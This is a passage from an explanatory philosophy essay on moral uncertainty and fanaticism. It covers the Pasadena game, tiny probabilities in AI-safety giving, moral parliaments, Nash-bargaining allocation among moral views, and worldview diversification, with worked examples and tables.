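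Expected value can also be undefined when every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, discusses the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses. Weighted by their probabilities, the outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These terms sum to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 1.04 if you add two gains for every loss, and other orders can give any total. Since the outcomes have no correct order, the game has no expected value.

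A small chance that someone will one day play such a game with moral stakes is enough to leave the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson gives this argument little weight, because we may know that nobody ever will. But he also argues that our actual evidence about the future plausibly supports a distribution that has no expected value. The Cauchy distribution from the argument about ancient Egypt has none either. If he is right, the director's first line, which multiplied a number of lives by a probability, describes only a small part of a sum that has no defined value. He thinks a stronger theory, which extends expected value to such cases, may make the comparison possible. Stochastic dominance can also still rank some options in such cases, which is a point in favour of Tarsney's approach.

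### Whether moral uncertainty makes the problem worse

MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism also arises outside moral uncertainty. They argue that ordinary people should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven, and that decision theorists have not settled how to handle that either. They say the best solution to that problem will probably work for moral theories too.

The problem has the same form whether the uncertainty is factual or moral, but the solutions to the factual version work less well for the moral one. A person can limit how much she wants for herself more easily than she can limit what morality might demand. She may know that a mugger who promises her an enormous reward is lying, but not know that a moral theory is false. And a factual story usually becomes less believable as the promised reward grows, whereas a moral theory can imply higher stakes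 without predicting anything that evidence could contradict.

Baker also argues that fanaticism counts against the expected choiceworthiness rule in particular, even if it is a problem for everyone when the facts are uncertain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to weigh probabilities somehow, so she needs a decision theory and must accept its faults. But if she is unsure about morality, she could avoid swamping by following her favourite theory or dividing influence among several. This comparison is fair, but it leaves out the faults of those alternatives, and a person who follows her favourite theory will still be a fanatic if that theory is the total view combined with expected value.

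Letting an unlikely theory settle a decision is not always fanatical. Szabo and colleagues note that if the theories a person finds likely are tied, it is reasonable to let a theory with a credence of 1 per cent break the tie.

### How small the real probabilities are

People who work on the distant future claim that their projects have far larger chances of making a difference than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. People routinely take precautions against dangers less likely than that. A single $100 donation lowers the risk by one in a trillion, because it pays for only a ten-millionth of the work.

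If ten million donors each ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference, together they give up a 1 in 100,000 chance that each of them would have thought worth funding. Voters are in a similar position, and few people think it fanatical to vote. The better test is therefore whether the whole project has a reasonable chance of success, rather than whether one donor is likely to make the difference. By that standard, a donor who believes the estimate can support AI safety without accepting fanaticism.

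Moral doubts lower the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, given the director's credences of 0.01 in the total view and 0.1 in the moral importance of digital minds. That is still above the 1 in a billion at which Wilkinson thinks Tarsney's rule takes effect. The case for AI safety does not require space settlement or digital minds, but the largest expected values depend on tiny credences in a galaxy full of digital minds. Anyone who decides by those expected values is acting on a tiny probability of enormous value, however likely her project is to work.

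The probabilities may also be smaller than they look. Defenders of high stakes often argue that even a 1 per cent chance that the stakes are high is enough. The reply to Thorstad's model, for example, gave 1 per cent credence to a nearly safe future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects to assigning such a probability to a bold claim without substantial new evidence. One per cent may be far too high for a claim about what will happen over millions of years, and nobody has a record of past successes to check it against.

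Refusing to spend $1 billion to prevent a catastrophe looks timid if the chance of success is 1 in 100,000, but spending it looks reckless if the chance is 1 in 10 trillion, even though with 10²⁴ future lives the expected value would still be 100 billion lives. The evidence does not clearly favour either figure, so a donor who rejects fanaticism has to judge which kind of case she is in before she can apply her rule.

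## Dividing influence or resources among moral views

Most of the methods so far combine the values that different moral views assign to each option and select the option with the highest total. A morally uncertain person could instead give each view a share of her money or influence, without adding up the values. Tomasik suggested something like this for someone unsure how much a chicken counts morally.

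Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this approach for charitable giving. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours deworming pills for children abroad and 40 per cent in one that favours local soup kitchens. On each view, the favoured cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If the two views share a scale, the expected choiceworthiness rule sends everything to deworming. Under proportional giving, deworming gets 60 per cent and the soup kitchens get 40.

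Some large donors already do something similar. Open Philanthropy, co-founded by Karnofsky and now called Coefficient Giving, adopted an approach it called "worldview diversification" for giving away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the organisation divided its credence among several worldviews, each combining moral and factual positions, and set aside some money for each.

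Proportional giving cannot be applied when a choice is all or nothing, and it ignores how the separate shares affect one another. More elaborate proposals are meant to solve both problems by imagining a representative for each view.

### A parliament of delegates

Nick Bostrom suggested the idea of a moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose this procedure:

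1. Each view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, for example one for each percentage point.
2. The delegates discuss the options. They may suggest new ones, trade votes or agree on a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The person ignores the lottery and chooses the option with the most votes.

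The delegates' belief in the lottery gives a majority some reason to bargain, because they think even ten delegates out of a hundred have a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. The last step ensures that the person never has to act on an option that nearly all the delegates reject.

Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

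| View | Delegates | Acceptable dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pie |
| Pigs count too, but clams hardly do | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals count | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare like the curry least. They would rather have a 40 per cent chance of the pie than a guaranteed curry, and with only this one decision to make, nobody can offer them anything in return. Without a deal, the result depends on the 20 delegates who object only to pork. If they vote for the linguine, it beats the pie by 50 votes to 40. If they vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other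 dishes. So the procedure does not guarantee a compromise, even when a fairly harmless one is available.

### Bargaining over a budget

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the debate with a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people.

1. List the options, including lotteries between them.
2. Choose a fallback, which stands for what happens if the representatives fail to agree.
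3. For each view, work out how much better each option is than the fallback. Discard any option that is worse than the fallback on some view.
4. Raise each view's gain to the power of the person's credence in that view, and multiply the results together.
5. Choose the option with the highest product.

Suppose a donor has credence p in a view on which only spending on the distant future has value. The rest of her credence is in a view on which only spending on people alive now has value. She gives a share x of her budget to the distant future. The whole budget would do a units of good on the first view and b units on the second, and the fallback is that nobody spends the money. The product is then

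(ax)^p × (b(1 − x))^(1 − p) = a^p × b^(1 − p) × x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p)

The first two factors on the right are the same for every split, so they don't affect which split is best. The remaining product is highest when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which means x = p. A donor with 1 per cent credence in the first view gives 1 per cent of her money to the distant future. If the future is a billion times larger, a becomes a billion times larger and the split stays the same. The expected choiceworthiness rule would give everything to the distant future whenever p × a exceeded (1 − p) × b.

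The formula needs no exchange rate between the views, because multiplying all of one view's values by a positive number never changes the choice. An amplified version of a theory therefore has no more influence than the original.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this captures what attracts people to splitting. The formula rates giving 1 per cent of the money to the distant future the same as holding a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of giving all of it, because both have the same expected gain on each view. Few people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

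Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the same formula but start from a market. Each moral view has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that view. Representatives may spend their shares alone or make deals with each other. If no deal would benefit everyone, the result is proportional giving. This also limits how much morality can demand. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in Singer's view and 90 per cent in the view that giving is admirable but optional. He may give 10 per cent of his savings to charity and buy a car with the rest. He may also give all of his savings away, since the representative of the second view would be equally content with that.

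### Deals that improve on a split

Two moral views can imply opposite choices. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane gives equal credence to the total view and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is seriously wrong. A fertility programme scores 10 on the total view and −10 on anti-natalism, and a contraception programme scores the reverse. Bed nets score 3 on both. If a representative of each view spends half the money on its favourite programme, the effects cancel and the result scores 0 on both views. Agreeing to spend everything on bed nets is better on both views.

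The deal changes with Jane's credences. If she has 80 per cent credence in the total view, its representative can do better without a deal than by agreeing to spend everything on nets. The formula then allocates about 56 per cent to the fertility programme, 44 per cent to nets and nothing to contraception. Both representatives still prefer this to an 80–20 split between the fertility and contraception programmes.

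A similar deal could settle a disagreement about the distant future. A person may have some credence in the total view and some in a view on which creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones has no value. If she expects a mixture of happy and miserable digital minds, the representatives of the two views may disagree about whether civilisation should survive. Both could gain from funding work that makes future lives less miserable, if she knows how to do that.

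Deals also help with Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a person should choose an option that she knows is not the best, because every alternative is reckless. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood that has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the animals in either shaft by blocking it with bricks, but those in the other shaft will then drown. If she blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. If she divides her bricks between the shafts, every animal will die. She thinks it equally likely that a canary counts as much as a giraffe and that it counts a quarter as much.

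| Option | Equal weight | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Applied literally, proportional giving would kill all the animals. If a coin toss instead decided which representative got to choose, the average result would be 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Both would rather block neither shaft. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give that option 16 and 8, which do not match the numbers of survivors, but the conclusion is the same.)

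Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine and two patients, also faces a Jackson case. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, with each view's worst score as the fallback, she should split the vial whenever her credence that chimpanzees count for nothing is between 4 and 98 per cent.

### Trading across decisions

When a person faces several decisions at once, the representatives can trade concessions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also spend $1 million either on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She has equal credence in the total view and in common-sense morality. Each cell lists the score on the total view first and the score on common-sense morality second.

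| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each under the formula, and both views score 0 on average. If she treats them as one decision, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both views because she follows each view on the question where it has the higher stakes.

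This trade can give an unlikely view more than its proportional share. If the fallback is each view's worst score among the three undominated options, the same combination is best whenever Jenny's credence in the total view is between 5 and 95 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, the whole $1 million goes to reducing extinction risk. The formula's result doesn't depend on how the total view's stakes compare with those of other theories, but it does depend on how they vary from one decision to another.

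Jenny's answer now depends on whether she considers the decisions together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as a serious fault. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament has the same problem. A parliament can also produce cycles of preference, and handling decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every view than some other series. Considering a lifetime of decisions together would avoid this, but nobody can do that. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense about which decisions to put before the delegates.

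Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, under which a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together, but she can't decide today on everything she will do for the rest of her life. This rule is sensible for Jenny. It also implies that two people with the same beliefs should sometimes act differently because one can plan further ahead.

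Bargaining between representatives does not always prevent self-defeating plans either. In Gustafsson's case of the newly published argument, neither representative can gain from a deal once the person has read the argument, and the theory with 60 per cent of her credence wins the vote. She therefore takes the partisan option instead of the compromise whatever she reads, just as she did after rescaling. Bargaining before she reads the argument would solve the problem only if she foresees the choice and keeps to the agreement.

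### All-or-nothing choices

Some choices allow no compromise between moral views. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless a bystander pushes George in front of it. The bystander has 10 per cent credence in a view on which pushing George is best and 90 per cent in one on which it violates his rights, and half-pushing him would satisfy neither view.

One solution gives each representative a lottery ticket, so that there is a 10 per cent chance of pushing George. Of the three philosophers, one finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative is to let the representatives bargain as though a lottery would decide, then choose the option that would have the highest chance of winning. George is then safe, as he would be under Newberry and Ord's voting procedure.

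But choosing the most likely winner ignores the stakes when the representatives have nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who has 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If this is her only decision and she has two options, the most likely winner is eating meat, which is hard to accept when she would give up so little by refusing. The representative of the permissive view might readily give up meat in return for a concession elsewhere, so here too the method needs a second decision to give a sensible answer.

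### The fallback and the number of views

When people bargain, the fallback is what would happen if their talks broke down. There is no real negotiation between moral views, so someone has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider each view's worst available outcome, a lottery between the views' favourite options, and doing nothing. In the budget example, all three lead to x = p if doing nothing leaves the money unspent. If the fallback were instead that all the money went to people alive now, the representative of the view favouring them would have no reason to give any of it up, and the distant future would get nothing, whatever the donor's credence in the view favouring it.

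A fallback can also give an unlikely view control. Suppose a donor has 99 per cent credence in one view and 1 per cent in another, and must choose between option A, which the likely view ranks higher, and option B, which the unlikely view ranks higher. On the likely view, B is one unit worse than A, and the fallback if bargaining fails is 1,001 units worse than A. On the unlikely view, A is one unit better than the fallback and B is 11 units better. The formula then selects B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than the expected choiceworthiness rule does, but is not immune to it.

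When money is at stake, Kaczmarek and colleagues' fallback is that each representative keeps its share. The comparison with property rights gives them a principled reason for this. The fallback prevents the problem in the budget example, though someone who rejects the comparison need not accept it.

How a person divides her views into separate theories matters much less here than it does under My Favourite Theory. Delegates in a parliament vote as individuals, so 90 utilitarian delegates have the same influence whether they form one party or ten parties that agree on the question. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same advantage because a gain raised to the power 0.4, multiplied by itself, equals that gain raised to the power 0.8.

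Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the credences out of the exponents, so the terms of a deal can depend on how views are counted. Suppose Jane, in the version of her case with 80 per cent credence in the total view, describes that view as two identical views with 40 per cent each. If all three representatives bargain together, the fertility programme's share rises from 56 to about 60 per cent. Putting the credences back into the exponents would remove this effect but also change some of the deals.

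### A model parliament

Rethink Priorities built an online tool for comparing these methods. The user chooses a set of worldviews that differ on questions such as how much animals and future people count and how much risk to accept. The tool scores hypothetical charitable projects under each worldview, then divides a budget among the projects.

In one example, the researchers modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. About two thirds of the delegates held utilitarian views, and a quarter of those prioritized reducing suffering. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and preventing global catastrophes.

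| Method | Recommended allocation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects to prevent global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for global health |
| Proportional shares, with or without bargaining | Spread most widely |

Delegates with the same opinions about the projects would spend the money very differently depending on the method. The researchers also warn that they found it hard to agree on the inputs, so the allocations are not advice about where to donate.

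Another of their tests qualifies the result that x = p. They gave every worldview equal representation and made one project, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats, ten times as large. The project had done poorly before, but it became a favourite under both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting. Multiplying all of a view's values by ten doesn't affect bargaining, but making one project ten times better changes how it compares with the others on every view that values its effects. A larger future can therefore attract more money under bargaining, mainly by changing what some representatives want to fund or trade for.

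### What the director would give up

Suppose the foundation director can divide her budget, and each option's results are proportional to the money it receives. If she gives 1 per cent to the distant project and the rest to saving people now, she saves 990 people now and, on her own figures, adds an expected benefit worth 1,000 lives in the distant future. The total of 1,990 is about 2 per cent of the 100,000 lives' worth of expected benefit she would get by giving everything to the distant project.

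Kaczmarek and colleagues can reply that such a loss exists only if the stakes on different views are comparable, which they think is doubtful for many pairs of theories. This reply helps someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying more than it helps the director, because the total view and presentism agree about the value of a life saved today, which makes their stakes easier to compare. Their other reply is that a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise between her views, not the best gamble. But people may die if she compromises, and giving a view's imaginary representative less than its share wrongs no one.

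Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected choiceworthiness rule, the one that rescales theories. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the paper as published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining, finding it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) defends diversification while allowing that maximising might be right for an ideal agent. He argues that people often miss the flaw in a plausible chain of reasoning, and that an estimate of enormous stakes may rest on such a flaw. Someone who always acts on the highest estimate therefore risks staking everything on a mistake. Ignoring unusual arguments is also dangerous, since conventional opinion has accepted slavery and factory farming. Giving each credible worldview a share of resources protects against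 both errors, because it limits the waste if a worldview is foolish and ensures that someone has been working on the problem if it is right.

Chappell adds that intuitions may contain information that is hard to put into a calculation, and that spending too much on one cause may bring diminishing returns that the calculation misses. The concern about diminishing returns matters little for most individual donors, who give little compared with what the world already spends on a problem.

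His argument gives the director a good reason not to fully trust a figure such as 10²⁰ lives, but it doesn't show that her share for the distant future should equal her credence in the total view. She could instead allow for error by cutting her estimates heavily and then maximising. Her credences are also as fallible as her estimates. Chappell acknowledges that the allocation is somewhat arbitrary. He bases the shares on credibility alone for simplicity, and is not sure how to account for the stakes without letting one worldview dominate the others again.

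He also thinks diversification matters most for society as a whole. A single donor might reasonably give everything to one cause to make up for others' neglect of it. If the director thinks society should spend 1 per cent of its charitable resources on the distant future, and it currently spends much less, this reasoning could lead her to spend her whole budget on the distant project.

### How far shares prevent fanaticism

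Dividing resources among moral views limits how much an unlikely moral theory can control, but it does not limit spending on unlikely factual possibilities. The representative of the total view may still spend its whole share on a project with one chance in a trillion of success. The effect of the director's 0.1 credence that digital minds matter therefore depends on what she doubts. If she is unsure about the factual question of whether computers can feel, the total view's representative still spends the full 1 per cent of the budget on the distant future. If she is unsure whether their feelings matter morally, she has to divide the total view into two versions, and the version that counts digital minds gets only 0.1 per cent of the budget, assuming her two doubts are independent.

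Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of Heiyau raises the same issue. She is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. If her doubt is about what insects can feel, as it seems to be, every representative that counts all sentient beings will make the same calculation, and giving each moral theory a share won't restrain her. Worldview diversification can, because its worldviews include factual positions. But its defenders then have to explain why she should treat some factual doubts this way and still use expected value for others, such as doubts about the weather.

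McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, argues that methods for handling moral uncertainty avoid fanaticism only by limiting the cases they cover. He starts from a result by the economist Tyler Cowen about moral theories that rank every pair of options and give some weight to welfare. Suppose option A is far better than B in every respect except welfare, and we keep adding welfare to B. Either B eventually becomes better, so that welfare outweighs everything else, or additional welfare eventually counts for almost nothing. McLaughlin thinks a method for handling moral uncertainty faces the same dilemma if it ranks every pair of options. In his view, a moral parliament avoids the dilemma because it does not cover every case. Anyone who adopts one to rescue a theory meant to cover every case therefore gives up that aim.

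This describes the parliament well, since Newberry and Ord leave much of the procedure to common sense. It fits the bargaining formula less well, because the formula gives an answer for any list of options, provided that their values have limits and the person has chosen a fallback. The formula avoids Cowen's dilemma mainly by allowing lotteries. Suppose a donor has 1 per cent credence in a view that favours the distant future, and must choose between two outcomes. The first is better than the fallback by 1 life on that view and by 100 on its rival. The second is better than the fallback by V lives on the distant-future view and by 1 on its rival. However large V becomes, the formula recommends a lottery with only about a 1 per cent chance of the second outcome.

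If she can't use a lottery and must rank the two outcomes, swamping returns once V is above 10¹⁹⁸. Even Newberry's figure of 10⁵⁴ lives, for a universe full of digital people, is far too small for that. McLaughlin is therefore right that a complete ranking would bring fanaticism back in principle, but in this example fanaticism would require a future far larger than anyone has proposed.
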